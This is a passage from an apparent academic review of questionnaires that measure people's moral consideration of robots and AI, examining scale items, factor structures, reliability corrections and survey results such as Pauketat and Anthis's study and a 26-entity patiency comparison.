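The responsibilities items concern the robot as a moral agent, with duties to respect human life, be honest and act peacefully. Someone who fears robots has good reason to agree with these items, and so does someone who reads "robots have a responsibility" loosely to mean that engineers should build robots safely. Researchers who want to study machines as agents can instead use Banks's 2019 Perceived Moral Agency scale. It separates morality from dependency, meaning reliance on programming or other human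 control, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024).

The capabilities items have even less to do with moral consideration. Respondents judge whether it is acceptable to build robots that lift more, see further, move or think faster, or jump higher than people, and whether robots may move like people. Someone can welcome all six kinds of robot as products without giving them moral consideration. Mays and colleagues named the scale after both rights and responsibilities, so they did not present all 30 items as a measure of moral patiency. A researcher who wants to measure patiency should use only the rights items.

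### The substratism scale

In *Substratism*, Ladak and colleagues (2026) developed a scale to measure substratism, which they define as the moral devaluation of AIs because of the non-biological material that underlies their thinking and makes up their physical form. In their first study, they found that a single factor best described the answers to a large pool of items, and they cut the pool to eight. They then confirmed the single factor in two further studies with independent samples. They preregistered all five of the project's studies, which had 2,129 participants in total.

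Scores correlated with perceived threat from AI, but weakly or not at all with other prejudices and their underlying causes. The scale therefore measures more than general hostility to outsiders, though some high scorers may fear AI more than they look down on silicon-based beings.

It is much easier to measure whether people devalue AI than why. Suppose that a woman gives AI no moral weight because she thinks that no AI can feel anything. If she would change her mind on learning that one could, she is not a substratist under the definition, because her reason is not what AI is made of. If she thinks that no AI can feel anything *because* it runs on silicon, it is harder to say whether she is a substratist. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) suggests that this second kind of belief is common. In six experiments, people treated robots differently from humans even when the robots were indistinguishable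 from humans, and regarded them as lacking consciousness and a soul. The researchers conclude that people accept a claim to consciousness from a biological organism but refuse the same claim from a silicon robot.

If that is right, people devalue AI because of what they believe about minds. Whether this belief is a prejudice is a philosophical question that can't be settled with a questionnaire, since some philosophers hold on reflection that consciousness needs a living body. A high score on the substratism scale shows that someone devalues AI, but further argument is needed to show that this is a bias.

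Earlier work used shorter measures. The Sentience Institute averaged two questions into an index of substratism, which it described as prejudice against entities made of non-carbon-based materials. In a preregistered survey of 300 US adults, *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* found that substratism was among the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AI. The two measures were almost certain to correlate, since a person who agrees that AIs matter less because of what they are made of has already agreed that AIs matter less.

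### Short measures in experiments

Instead of using these scales, many experimenters ask a few questions of their own or adapt some from earlier research, partly to save time. Anthis and colleagues asked AIMS respondents how much moral concern they should show for each of 11 kinds of robots and AIs, with a single slider for each. The PMP would have required 198 ratings instead of 11.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) measured moral patiency with two questions, answered from 0 to 100. One was "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?" and the other was how far the entity deserves moral concern. In *I saw it on YouTube* (2020), Küster and colleagues also used two questions, asking whether a robot should receive compassion and fairness and whether it deserved protection from harm. *Anti Robot Speciesism* used a four-item measure of moral concern adapted from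 Bastian and colleagues (2012).

These measures are very consistent. Both pairs had an alpha of .88, which for two items means a correlation of about .79, and the four items had an alpha of .89, for an average correlation of about .67. The questions also directly address whether harming the machine is wrong, which the PMP and the rights scale leave out. But two items are too few to test whether they reflect one construct. A one-factor model would have to estimate two loadings from one correlation, which leaves −1 degrees of freedom, so no data could contradict it. Küster and colleagues' first question also combines compassion with fairness, so a respondent who would grant a robot only one of them cannot answer accurately.

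With so few items, a small change in wording can change which construct is measured. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024), Banks showed 422 US residents a video of a humanoid robot called Ray. She defined moral patiency as whether and how people should consider a robot's welfare when deciding how to act, but she measured it with a single statement, "Ray can experience pain". *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* used almost the same item to measure mind perception. Banks wanted short, simple items because she was studying snap judgments. Still, the "moral patiency" results of the two studies are answers to different questions.

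The difference matters because ratings of a robot's consciousness and of the moral consideration it deserves do not always rise together. Küster and colleagues showed 160 people a video of one of three robots: Atlas, a humanoid; Spot, which resembles a dog; or a Roomba vacuum cleaner. In some of the Atlas and Spot videos, a person abused the robot, for instance by hitting it with a hockey stick. People who saw Atlas abused thought it deserved more compassion and protection than people who saw it unharmed, but they did not rate it as significantly more conscious. They also gave the abused Atlas more moral consideration than the abused Spot, again without a significant difference in consciousness ratings. When the robots were unharmed, people rated Spot as more conscious than Atlas but no more deserving of moral consideration.

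Küster and colleagues interpret this as a likely separation between consciousness and moral status. Their evidence is a little weaker than that, because in each case the robots differed significantly on either consciousness or patiency but not both, and a study of this size can easily miss a difference. Still, the result gives experimenters a reason not to substitute a question about minds for one about moral consideration.

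Single questions can also be hard to interpret. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), another study of reactions to robot abuse, asked people whether it was morally acceptable to treat the robot as the person in the video had. As with the AIMS statement about torture, people may disapprove without being concerned for the robot itself. The researchers then asked about the same actions towards an animal, which gives some basis for comparison. Another question asked both whether society should have rules on how people treat robots and whether robots should have legal protection. Someone who supports rules against vandalising delivery robots purely to protect property, but does not support robot rights, would agree with one part of the question and disagree with the other.

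### What the checklist ratings mean

The HRI Scale Database rates each scale by how many of 13 yes-or-no checks it passes. Its entry *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* gives the 2019 version a score of 5 out of 13 (38%) and still labels it the most up-to-date version. The PMP passes 12 checks (92%), and the Robot Rights and Responsibilities scale passes 11 (85%).

| Check | MCRS (2019) | PMP | Rights scale |
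|---|---|---|---|
| Defined the construct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final items capture the construct as defined | No | Yes | No |
| Discussed how they generated items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten people per initial item | No | Yes | No |
| Ran a factor analysis or similar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explained the number of factors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reported all initial items | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reported loadings for all items | No | No | Yes |
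| Described how they removed items | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listed the final items | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tested the factor structure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reported reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reported a validity test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nearly all of these checks concern what the developers did and reported. The 2019 MCRS rated low partly because its paper is only two pages long. If Nomura and colleagues had added a formal definition, the initial and final items, the loadings and an account of which items they removed, the score would have risen from 5 out of 13 (38%) to 10 (77%) without any new responses. The omissions are still serious, because other researchers cannot judge items they cannot see. But a score of 38% does not mean that the scale measures moral consideration less than half as well as the PMP does.

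The last two checks only require the developers to have reported a test, so a scale passes whether its alpha was .70 or .95, and however much or little it predicted.

The one check on content compares the items with the developers' own definition. The rights scale fails it, presumably because 11 of its 30 items are about something other than the attitudes to "robot rights entitlement" that Mays and colleagues set out to measure. The PMP passes because its definition, "the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration", is broad enough to cover almost any statement about how to treat a robot well, including that people should obey it. The check is therefore easier to pass with a vague definition. Every check has equal weight, so failing this one lowers a scale's score by about eight percentage points, the same as omitting the list of loadings.

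### Reading the items side by side

A better test of an item's content is to replace "robot" with "newborn". Nobody disputes that a newborn is a moral patient and not a moral agent, so people should readily accept the item if it is about patiency. The table applies this test to selected items and also considers whether each would make sense for a chatbot without a body. The verdicts are judgments about the wording, not survey results.

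| Item | Counts towards | True of a newborn? | Makes sense for a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?" | Two-item patiency measure | Yes, very wrong | Only if the researcher explains what harms it |
| "This robot should be respected." | PMP, authority | Yes | Yes |
| "This robot should be obeyed." | PMP, authority | No | Yes |
| "This robot should be protected from violent or lewd media." | PMP, purity | Yes | Yes, but with a different meaning |
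| "This robot should be freed from control by others." | PMP, liberty | No | Yes |
| "Robots should be allowed to become citizens of a country." | Rights | Yes | Only if it is clear what counts as one chatbot |
| "Robots should be allowed to vote." | Rights | No | Only if it is clear what counts as one chatbot |
| "Robots have a responsibility to respect human life." | Responsibilities | No | Yes |
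| It is OK to create robots that "can jump higher than any person can" | Capabilities | No | No |

Banks and Bowman could reasonably object that a newborn is the wrong comparison, because a robot might one day have opinions and plans, as adults do, and overriding an adult's plans can wrong her even if it causes no pain. If so, the liberty items belong in a measure of patiency, as does having one's opinions considered. But the score then depends on what respondents believe about the robot's abilities. A respondent who thinks that a robot can suffer but cannot plan will reject those items, however much they think its suffering counts. The objection also doesn't justify including "should be obeyed", since even adults with full moral status have no general claim to other people's obedience.

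Several of the PMP's 18 statements would change meaning if a researcher replaced "robot" with "chatbot", even though all would still be grammatical and none strictly requires a body. Talking to a chatbot is the normal way to use one, so "should be engaged in conversation" would no longer express any particular consideration for it. The purity items would sound like advice on training data. A parent who wants a homework chatbot to give clean answers would agree, for her child's sake rather than the chatbot's, that it should consume only wholesome information.

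*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* asks about harm in general terms to cover very different machines, so respondents may interpret the question differently. People know roughly what it means to harm a robot dog, because they can picture someone kicking it. For a chatbot, one respondent may think of insults, another of deletion and a third of a software update, but all three answer on the same 0-to-100 scale. A lower score for chatbots than for robots could mean that people care less about chatbots, or only that they could not think of a way to hurt one.

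Only one of the six capabilities in the rights scale, thinking faster than humans, clearly applies to a chatbot. The rights fit chatbots better, but many of them assume an individual that can be counted. A company may run one model in many conversations at once, and respondents can't tell whether "allowed to vote" would mean one vote for the model or one for each conversation.

Five of the rights, however, suit a chatbot at least as well as a robot. They are the rights to decide on improvements to one's own programming, control one's source code, control access to one's internal states, have a say in updates, and decide when one gets turned off. Few other existing items cover things that people actually do to chatbots. But someone who believes that a chatbot has interests could still reject all five because she thinks people must be able to inspect, correct and shut down a powerful AI. Her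 low score would reflect concern for human safety rather than indifference to the chatbot.

Some researchers have asked about machine equivalents of basic needs. *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots* used a questionnaire about the Telenoid, a remote-controlled humanoid, that included "Does the Telenoid have a right to electricity?" among its items on moral relations. It also asked whether respondents would store the robot in a broom cupboard, which would not apply to a chatbot. Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems instead, including whether one with subjective experience should have "computing rights". Of the 231 AI researchers who answered, 35% agreed, 40% disagreed, 20% were in the middle and 5% were unsure. Electricity and computing time are plausible equivalents of food, but a right to either matters morally only if lacking it is bad for the machine.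 A robot that loses power may simply stop, and a respondent who believes this can deny it a right to electricity while still thinking that its interests matter.

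## Do the scales capture one construct or several?

The scales ask about very different things, from whether people should obey a robot to whether a robot may adopt a child, but the answers can still reflect one attitude. If people who support one kind of consideration for AI nearly always support the others, a finding made with one scale should hold for the rest. Otherwise, two studies of "moral consideration" may be about different attitudes. To find out, researchers have to give several measures to the same people.

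### One survey with several measures

Pauketat and Anthis did this in 2021 for *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* (2022). They kept the 283 of their 300 participants who passed an attention check. Their definition of "robots/AI", like the one in the AIMS survey, included entities that may exist only in the future.

| Measure | Example of content | Answer format | Alpha |
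|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness towards AI (3 items) | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too" | Agreement, 1–7 | .91 |
| Rights activism (3 items) | "I would join an online campaign against the discrimination of robots/AI" | Agreement, 1–7 | .93 |
| Policy support (6 items) | A ban on cruel punishment of fully autonomous AI | Agreement, 1–5 | .89 |
| Mind perception, AI of 2021 (6 items) | Having feelings; thinking analytically | 0–100 | .82 |
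| Mind perception, future AI (6 items) | The same capacities | 0–100 | .86 |
| Worth of AI's feelings (one question on current AI, one on future AI) | Whether they are worth the same as human feelings | "Not at all" to "definitely", 1–7 | – |
| 12-entity MES | The circle in which "robots" belong | Four zones, 0–3 | .80 |

Pauketat and Anthis scored the fairness items so that high numbers meant exclusion. With those scores reversed, a higher score on every measure means more moral consideration or more perceived mind.

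The three measures of how people should treat AI correlated very strongly with one another. Fairness correlated at .81 with policy support and .80 with activism, and activism correlated at .77 with policy support. The MES correlated much more weakly with these measures, at .24 to .30, and its correlation of .08 with mind perception for current AI was not distinguishable from zero. With 283 people, the true correlation between the MES and policy support plausibly lies between about .19 and .40, and the one between fairness and policy support between about .77 and .85, so chance cannot account for the gap.

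### Correcting for unreliability

The MES was less reliable than the other measures, so part of the gap could be noise. Random error adds variation to a score but is unrelated to anything else, so it pulls every correlation towards zero. The size of the pull is known. If two attitudes correlate at some true value, the scores correlate at that value times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing by that square root undoes the damage:

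corrected r = r / √(α₁ · α₂)

After correction for unreliability, the correlation with policy support is .81 / √(.91 × .89) = .90 for fairness and .30 / √(.80 × .89) = .36 for the MES.

| Pair of measures | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and policy support | .81 | .90 |
| Fairness and activism | .80 | .87 |
| Activism and policy support | .77 | .85 |
| Future mind perception and policy support | .60 | .69 |
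| Current mind perception and policy support | .43 | .50 |
| MES and policy support | .30 | .36 |
| MES and fairness | .26 | .30 |
| MES and activism | .24 | .28 |
| MES and current mind perception | .08 | .10 |

So unreliability explains very little of the gap. However, the correction assumes that alpha is the right estimate of reliability, and alpha doesn't account for answers that change from week to week. Replacing .80 with the short form's five-week reliability of .61 raises the corrected correlation between the MES and policy support to .41, still less than half of .90. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If mood or answering habits push both scores in the same direction, .90 is too high.

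The .36 is also too high because two of the 12 entities on this version of the MES are "robots" and "AI", so the total overlaps with the attitude it is supposed to predict. A total's correlation with an outcome is the sum of its parts' correlations with that outcome, each multiplied by the part's standard deviation divided by the total's. The MES total had a standard deviation of 4.78. Suppose, for illustration, that the two machine answers added together had a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlated at .6 with policy support. They would contribute 1.5 × .6 / 4.78, or .19, to the observed .30, and the ten people, animals, plants and reefs would contribute the other .11. The real split may be different, but the breadth of a person's concern for living things probably predicts their attitude to AI even less well than the correlations indicate.

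### What the factor analysis found

Pauketat and Anthis then put all 38 items into one exploratory factor analysis and tried models with one to six factors. The one-factor model fit very poorly, with a TLI of .50 and an RMSEA of .139, so the 38 items do not measure one thing. The TLI is calculated from chi-squares of 8,407 on 703 degrees of freedom for the baseline model and 4,280 on 665 for the one-factor model.

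The six-factor model fitted best. Its RMSEA of .069 is fair, but its TLI of .88 is still below .90.

| Factor, as the researchers named it | Items that loaded on it | Size of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Practical consideration | All items on fairness, activism and policy; worth of future AI's feelings | .52 to 1.00 |
| Comfortable expansion | Seven MES entities, including a neighbour, a refugee, a murderer and a chicken | .43 to .78 |
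| Current emotion | Feelings of current AI, and their worth | .45 to .93 |
| Future emotion | Feelings of future AI | .86 to .93 |
| Cognition perception | Thinking and self-control of current and future AI | .49 to .82 |
| Novel expansion | Apple tree, AI, robot | .35 to .46 |

The method allowed the factors to correlate, so a loading is closer to a regression weight than to a correlation. It measures how an item relates to one factor with the others held constant.

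The last factor is the weakest. The apple tree loads highest on it, at .46, and the chicken, the chimpanzee and the coral reef have small loadings (.26 to .29). The factor looks more like concern for nonhuman things than concern for new kinds of entity. The robot and AI items load on it at .35 and .37, but they load slightly higher on practical consideration, at .37 and .39. So people's answers about which circle an AI belongs in are related to their views on AI rights at least as much as to their answers about apple trees. Under the common rule of keeping only items that load at .40 or more, a researcher would drop both machine items, and only the apple tree would remain on the factor.

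Pauketat and Anthis grouped the six factors into three broader dimensions: mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. The grouping is sensible, but it is their interpretation, and the three-factor model they ran fit poorly (TLI = .68, RMSEA = .111). A better test would be to fit a confirmatory model, in which the six factors depend on three broader ones, to data from new respondents. The sample was also rather small, at about seven people per item when the rule of thumb is ten.

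A factor structure found in one sample can fail to replicate in another. *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of questionnaires, describes a scale of people's confidence in dealing with robots whose developers first found two factors. The two-factor model fitted a new sample poorly (RMSEA = .097). After the developers removed some items, a one-factor model fitted well (RMSEA = .066), and the English version gave the same result.

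### The measures have different predictors

Two measures of the same attitude should also relate to other variables in the same way. In Pauketat and Anthis's study, 30 demographic and psychological variables together explained 70% of the variance in fairness towards AI, 66% in activism and 63% in policy support, but only 17% in the MES.

The contrast is even larger after adjusting for chance. With 30 predictors and 282 people, chance alone would explain about 11% (30/281) of the variance in any outcome. After the usual adjustment, the predictors explain 66% of the variance in fairness and 7% in the MES.

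The table gives standardised coefficients for selected predictors. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the predictors entered before or with it are held constant.

| Predictor | Fairness towards AI | MES |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism | −.48 | −.18 |
| Techno-animism (seeing life or spirit in technology) | .38 | .02 |
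| Identifying as a science fiction fan | .36 | .07 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | .29 | .08 |
| Seeing oneself as a global citizen | .16 | .23 |
| Tendency to think abstractly | .00 | .19 |

Science fiction fans tend to score higher on fairness towards AI, but being a fan has little to do with how wide a person's moral circle is. Abstract thinking is related to the width of the moral circle but hardly to fairness towards AI. Substratism has only a small coefficient for the MES, and it was no longer significant once Pauketat and Anthis corrected for the number of tests. Even this small effect may come from the scale's two machine items.

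The comparison of age groups supports the same conclusion. Average policy support, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.68 among people aged 18 to 25, 2.20 among those aged 42 to 57 and 1.81 among those aged 58 to 76. Average MES scores did not differ significantly, and the highest, 17.90 out of 36, was in the group aged 42 to 57. This comparison adds only a little evidence, because the oldest group had only 22 members and the analysis was not preregistered.

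One objection to reading much into the 70% and the 17% is that many of the predictors are about AI or technology, so they were always going to do better on outcomes about AI. A list of predictors about nature and strangers would probably have narrowed the gap. But this objection assumes that a wide moral circle and concern for AI have different sources, which partly supports treating them as separate constructs.

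### Do the answer formats create the factors?

A more serious worry is that the factors come from the questionnaire's answer formats. Some people agree with most statements, and others avoid the ends of a slider. These habits affect every question in the same format, so they can make two scores correlate even if the underlying attitudes are unrelated. In this survey, fairness, activism and policy support all used agreement sliders, mind perception used a slider from 0 to 100, and the MES used four zones. The factors match these differences in format fairly closely.

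Research on trust in AI has the same problem. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) pooled items from several trust questionnaires. Two factors matched the paper's own scales of cognitive and affective trust, and a third came mostly from a separate questionnaire about moral trust. The paper took this as evidence that the scales are distinct. It may be, but items from one questionnaire usually share both a topic and a layout, and factor analysis alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

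Pauketat and Anthis's data contain one clear hint that participants tended to agree with items regardless of content. The activism measure began with six items, three for AI rights and three against, such as signing a petition to protect people from harmful robots. Participants who agreed with one set tended to agree with the other, although people who would campaign for AI should mostly refuse to campaign against it. The researchers dropped the three opposing items because they made the scale unreliable. Participants may have been confused, as Pauketat and Anthis suggest, or some may be willing to sign any petition, or want both robots and people protected. But a tendency to agree with everything would produce the same result. Agreeing with any of the remaining activism items favoured AI, as it did for the fairness items, so this tendency could raise both scores together.

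If a shared response habit makes up a fifth of the variance in each of two scores, it adds .20 to their correlation. Policy support correlates .30 with the MES and .81 with fairness. To explain that whole gap, habits tied to agreement sliders would have to make up about half of the variance in both fairness and policy support, which seems far too much.

Several results also cut across the formats:

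- The mind perception items all used the same slider but split into three factors. Answers about thinking went together for current and future AI, while answers about feelings did not.
- The two questions about the worth of AI's feelings had identical formats. The one about current AI loaded mainly with current emotion, and the one about future AI with the items on fairness and rights.
- The robot and AI items on the MES loaded partly with the agreement sliders, although they used zones.
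- Most substratism items are worded against AI, so people who agree with everything would score high on both substratism and fairness. That would push the link between the two upwards, yet it is strongly negative.

So formats probably strengthen the boundaries between the measures but do not create them.

People may also adjust their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just said that fairness applies to AI may feel obliged to support a law protecting it. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) addressed this problem in a study where people's ratings of an AI application's moral qualities predicted whether they found it acceptable. The researchers recalculated each application's moral ratings by averaging those of people with opposing views on its acceptability, so that it wouldn't get a good moral rating merely because many people accepted it. The moral qualities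 still predicted 46.6% of the variance in acceptability. This method can't be applied to Pauketat and Anthis's data, because it requires many applications to compare and they asked about AI as a single group. The result does suggest that a desire for consistency is not the main reason such ratings are correlated.

Respondents may also picture different kinds of AI, which is a harder problem because better formats would not solve it. The definition covered everything from existing robots to copies of human brains. Someone who pictures a brain copy has good reason to say it has feelings and deserves fair treatment and legal protection, while someone who pictures a warehouse robot may reject all three. If people differ in this way, the AI measures will correlate strongly even among respondents with identical moral views.

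### One attitude to AI or several?

The simplest account is that people have one attitude to the treatment of AI, which is largely separate from how broadly they care about other entities. This fits the three practical measures very well, since their corrected correlations (.85 to .90) exceed .80, the point above which researchers commonly stop treating factors as distinct. A study that used only the fairness items would have reached much the same conclusions as one that used only the policy items.

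*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar result for opposition to AI. Researchers asked whether people object to four uses of AI on moral grounds, and a single factor best explained the answers. Objecting to the use of AI is not the same as denying it moral consideration, and someone could object because they worry about exploiting machines. But both studies suggest that people often answer questions about AI based on their general view of AI.

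That general view does not seem to be simple enthusiasm for technology. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, people who said they related well to machines were hardly more likely to favour fairness towards AI (coefficient .04). With the other variables held constant, positive emotions predicted support for fairness, but negative emotions and fear of losing jobs to robots barely did. If the fairness items measured only whether people like AI, negative emotions should have predicted lower support.

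Mind perception provides the strongest evidence for several dimensions. Its corrected correlation with policy support was .50 for current AI and .69 for future AI, so the two are related but far from identical. People can also believe an AI thinks without believing it feels, which is why the items about thinking and feeling formed separate factors. This is another reason not to use questions about mind, especially cognition, as a proxy for moral consideration.

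The evidence that moral consideration itself has several dimensions is weaker. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that the practical measures might reflect support for institutional change, while the MES and mind perception reflect how far individuals extend their own concern. The machine items on the MES do not fit this division well. Placing an AI in one's own moral circle is about as personal as any judgement in the survey, yet it loaded slightly more with the items on petitions and policies than with the apple tree item.

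Grouping respondents instead of items gave a similar result. Pauketat and Anthis sorted people into three clusters by their answers and their emotions about AI. One cluster of 63 people scored high on nearly everything, one of 110 scored low, and another of 110 fell in between. The clusters seem to lie along a single dimension from little consideration to a lot, but such a gradient was likely because most of the scores in the analysis were about AI and already correlated. Three clusters was also a compromise, since one statistical criterion favoured two and another favoured eight.

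The survey also predates the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT. On average, participants used AI or saw media about it only a few times a year. People with little experience of something tend to answer every question about it from one vague impression, which produces high correlations. The 2021 data can't show whether people who now use AI at work every day separate fairness, legal rights and personal concern more sharply than they did then.

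### When the predictor repeats the outcome

Substratism was among the strongest predictors in the survey, but the items that measured it overlap with the outcomes. One of the six items was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and the outcomes included a question on whether future artificial beings' feelings are worth the same as human feelings. Anyone who agrees with the item has practically answered the question.

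The overlap probably goes further. The substratism item copies the first item of Caviola, Everett and Faber's *Speciesism Scale*, with "artificial beings" in place of "animals". Both measures have six items, exactly one of which is reverse-scored. In the *Speciesism Scale*, that item supports basic legal rights for chimpanzees, such as a prohibition of torture. If the substratism measure followed the same model, its reverse-scored item was about basic rights for AI, which would make it nearly the same as the policy items.

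Even one such item makes a considerable difference. Suppose a predictor and an outcome have six items each, and items correlate at .50 within each scale and at .20 across the two. Each total then has a variance of 6 + 30 × .50 = 21. The covariance between the totals is 36 × .20 = 7.2, so their correlation is 7.2 / 21 = .34.

Suppose one item in the predictor is now replaced with a paraphrase of an outcome item. The paraphrase correlates at .80 with the item it paraphrases, at .50 with the other five outcome items, and at .20 with the rest of the predictor. The covariance rises to 9.3 and the predictor's variance falls to 18, so the correlation between the scales becomes 9.3 / √(18 × 21), or .48. With two paraphrases it would be .62. The underlying attitudes haven't changed, and the problem is hard to detect from the predictor's alpha, which a single paraphrase lowers only from .86 to .80.

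The coefficients in the survey fit this explanation. Substratism was most strongly related to fairness towards AI (−.48), less to future mind perception (−.30) and least to the MES (−.18), which is also roughly the order of how closely their wording resembles the substratism items. A genuine prejudice could produce the same order, because it should affect views about AI's moral claims more than views about its abilities. Pauketat and Anthis published their data and materials, so others could separate the two explanations by removing every substratism item that repeats an outcome and checking how much of the correlation remains.

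Some evidence suggests that substratism is more than a general preference for hierarchy. It correlated at only .16 with social dominance orientation, the wish for some groups to rank above others, and *Substratism* reports weak links with other prejudices. But these correlations don't show whether substratism differs from low moral consideration for AI, which is difficult to settle because the items measuring the two are similarly worded.

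### Why one scale has six factors and another has one

The PMP has six factors, the rebuilt MCRS three, and the 2026 substratism scale one. Factor analysis can only find dimensions among the items researchers include, so these different counts are not evidence that moral consideration has six parts in one group of respondents and one in another.

The PMP's dimensions came from theory before anyone answered its items. Banks sorted the stories in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* by moral foundation, and the finished scale has three items for each foundation. Three similar items, such as two about protecting the robot from bad influences and one about wholesome information, will usually form a factor. If the developers had added three items on pain, they might well have found a seventh factor. The fit of the six-factor model shows that people distinguish these six groups of statements,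 but it doesn't rule out other dimensions.

A scale can also have six factors and still reflect one broad attitude. If every pair of PMP factors correlated at .80, a single dimension would account for (1 + 5 × .80) / 6, or 83%, of the variance in the six scores. Researchers can test for a broad attitude by fitting a model in which one general factor explains the correlations among the six. This model replaces the 15 correlations between factors with six loadings, so it has nine more degrees of freedom than the six-factor model and could fail to fit. Its fit matters more than that of the six-factor model when deciding whether to report one PMP score or six.

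Ladak and colleagues took the opposite approach with substratism and wrote many items about one narrow idea. The large pool of items had a single factor, which is evidence that they measure one construct. The later confirmation with eight of those items is weaker evidence, since all the items in the pool already correlated with one another. No analysis of these items could reveal that concern for AI has other parts, because the items do not cover them.

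The same holds for the rights scale by Mays and colleagues, which could have had no capabilities factor without its items on capabilities.

The choice of entities matters as well as the choice of items. Tzelios and colleagues (2022; catalogued in the HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception*, 2025) found that mind perception has a single dimension. People in their study rated human and nonhuman entities on capacities ranging from remembering and self-control to hunger and pain. But in Pauketat and Anthis's survey, thinking and feeling formed separate dimensions. The results may not conflict. If people rate everything from objects to adult humans, entities with more thought mostly have more feeling too, so ratings of the two rise together. If they rate only AI, many will say that it thinks but doesn't feel. A researcher who wants to know whether people see feelings in chatbots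 should therefore not rely on a single mind score that worked well across people and animals.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study seems to have given the same people the PMP, the 2025 MCRS and the 2026 substratism scale, so nobody knows how closely the scales agree. Two of them could correlate at .90 and be interchangeable, or at .40 and measure mostly different things. Either result would be compatible with good reliability and fit in each scale's own studies.

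Some later surveys contain several shorter measures. The Sentience Institute's 2021 AIMS survey has indices of substratism, techno-animism and anthropomorphism, among others, so researchers could use it to check some of the 2022 findings on a second sample. They would have to account for its scoring of "no opinion" as the midpoint of the scale, which gives a person with no opinion on anything 4 out of 7 on every item. If the average respondent is well below 4 on two indices, a group of such people will make the indices correlate more strongly, even though they expressed no view. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* measured mind, moral agency and moral patiency in one study, but used only two items each for agency and patiency.

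A better study would have participants place robots and AI in the MES's zones and also rate them on agreement sliders, then do the same for animals and strangers. If format drives the results, answers about AI and animals on the same slider should correlate more strongly than answers about AI on a slider and in zones. If people have a distinct attitude to AI, the second correlation should be stronger. Everyone would need to answer about the same described system, such as a customer service chatbot without a body, so that differences in what they imagine are not mistaken for differences in moral concern. Researchers would also need to check the substratism items for overlap with the outcomes before using them as a predictor.

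## Experiments that change which AI is described

Respondents who are asked about "robots" or "AI" have to decide for themselves which machine to think of. Experimenters can instead describe a particular system and vary the description. A score for AI in general can be used in place of a score for ChatGPT or a robot dog only if the answers barely change with the description. If they change a lot, a low score for "AI" may reflect the machine that people happened to picture.

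### Twenty-six entities on one scale

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports the widest comparison. Its 975 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each rated 13 entities picked at random from 14 AIs and 12 other things, such as a rock, a river, an ant and a toddler, after reading two sentences about each entity and seeing a photograph of it. The patiency score is the average of the answers to the study's two questions on harm and moral concern, each given from 0 to 100.

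A rock scored 11.7 and an adult human scored 95.4. All 14 AIs scored between the rock and the ant, the lowest-scoring animal. The table groups 12 of the AIs from highest to lowest score. A large gap is at least 0.8 standard deviations, a medium gap is 0.5 to 0.8, and a small gap is less than 0.5.

| AIs | Gap above a rock, a plate and a hard drive | Gap below an ant |
|---|---|---|
| Jennie, a robot puppy (35.9), and Sophia, a humanoid robot | Medium or large | Medium |
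| Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car | Medium or large | Large |
| ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa | At least small | Large |
| The voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Cicero | At least small | Large |
| Roomba, a vacuum cleaner (18.4) | At least small for the rock and plate, no clear gap for the hard drive | Large |

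A general label seems good enough for comparing AI with animals. Pauketat and Anthis found that people place "artificial intelligence" and "robots" further from the centre of their moral circle than apple trees and murderers, and no named product scored above an ant. The label is much worse for comparing one AI with another, or one year with another. Jennie, a robot puppy, scored nearly twice as high as Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. If people pictured a Roomba in one survey and Jennie in the next, the average for "robots" could almost double without anyone having changed their mind.

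Answers also vary between kinds of AI that are not yet available. When Anthis and colleagues asked about 11 kinds, people gave the most moral concern to digital copies of human brains and to human-like robots, and the least to AI characters in video games. In *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, people attributed more feeling to future AIs than to current ones, and they also valued future AIs' feelings more.

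The four AIs at the top of the table all have physical bodies. The Tesla stands out among them because people credited it with no more feeling than ChatGPT but thought it more wrong to harm. This may be because a car is expensive and often has people inside. The researchers accept that their two questions can't fully separate a wrong to an AI from a wrong to its owner, but after an extra analysis they concluded that property damage probably doesn't explain the results. The river's score gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. People thought the river had almost no mind, yet its patiency score was far above that of every AI, presumably because they were thinking of the fish in it or the towns downstream. Some of the car's score may likewise come from its passengers.

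The study also tests discriminant validity, because participants answered two questions on each of agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency. A model with those four factors has 14 degrees of freedom, so it could have fit the data poorly. The researchers found strong support for it and only weak support for models with one or two factors. So people do distinguish whether an entity can feel from whether it is wrong to harm it. Among the AIs, perceived agency and experience together explained only 18% of the variation in moral patiency. The regression predicts a patiency score of about 17 out of 100 even for an AI perceived to have no agency or experience.

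### Which features make harm seem worse

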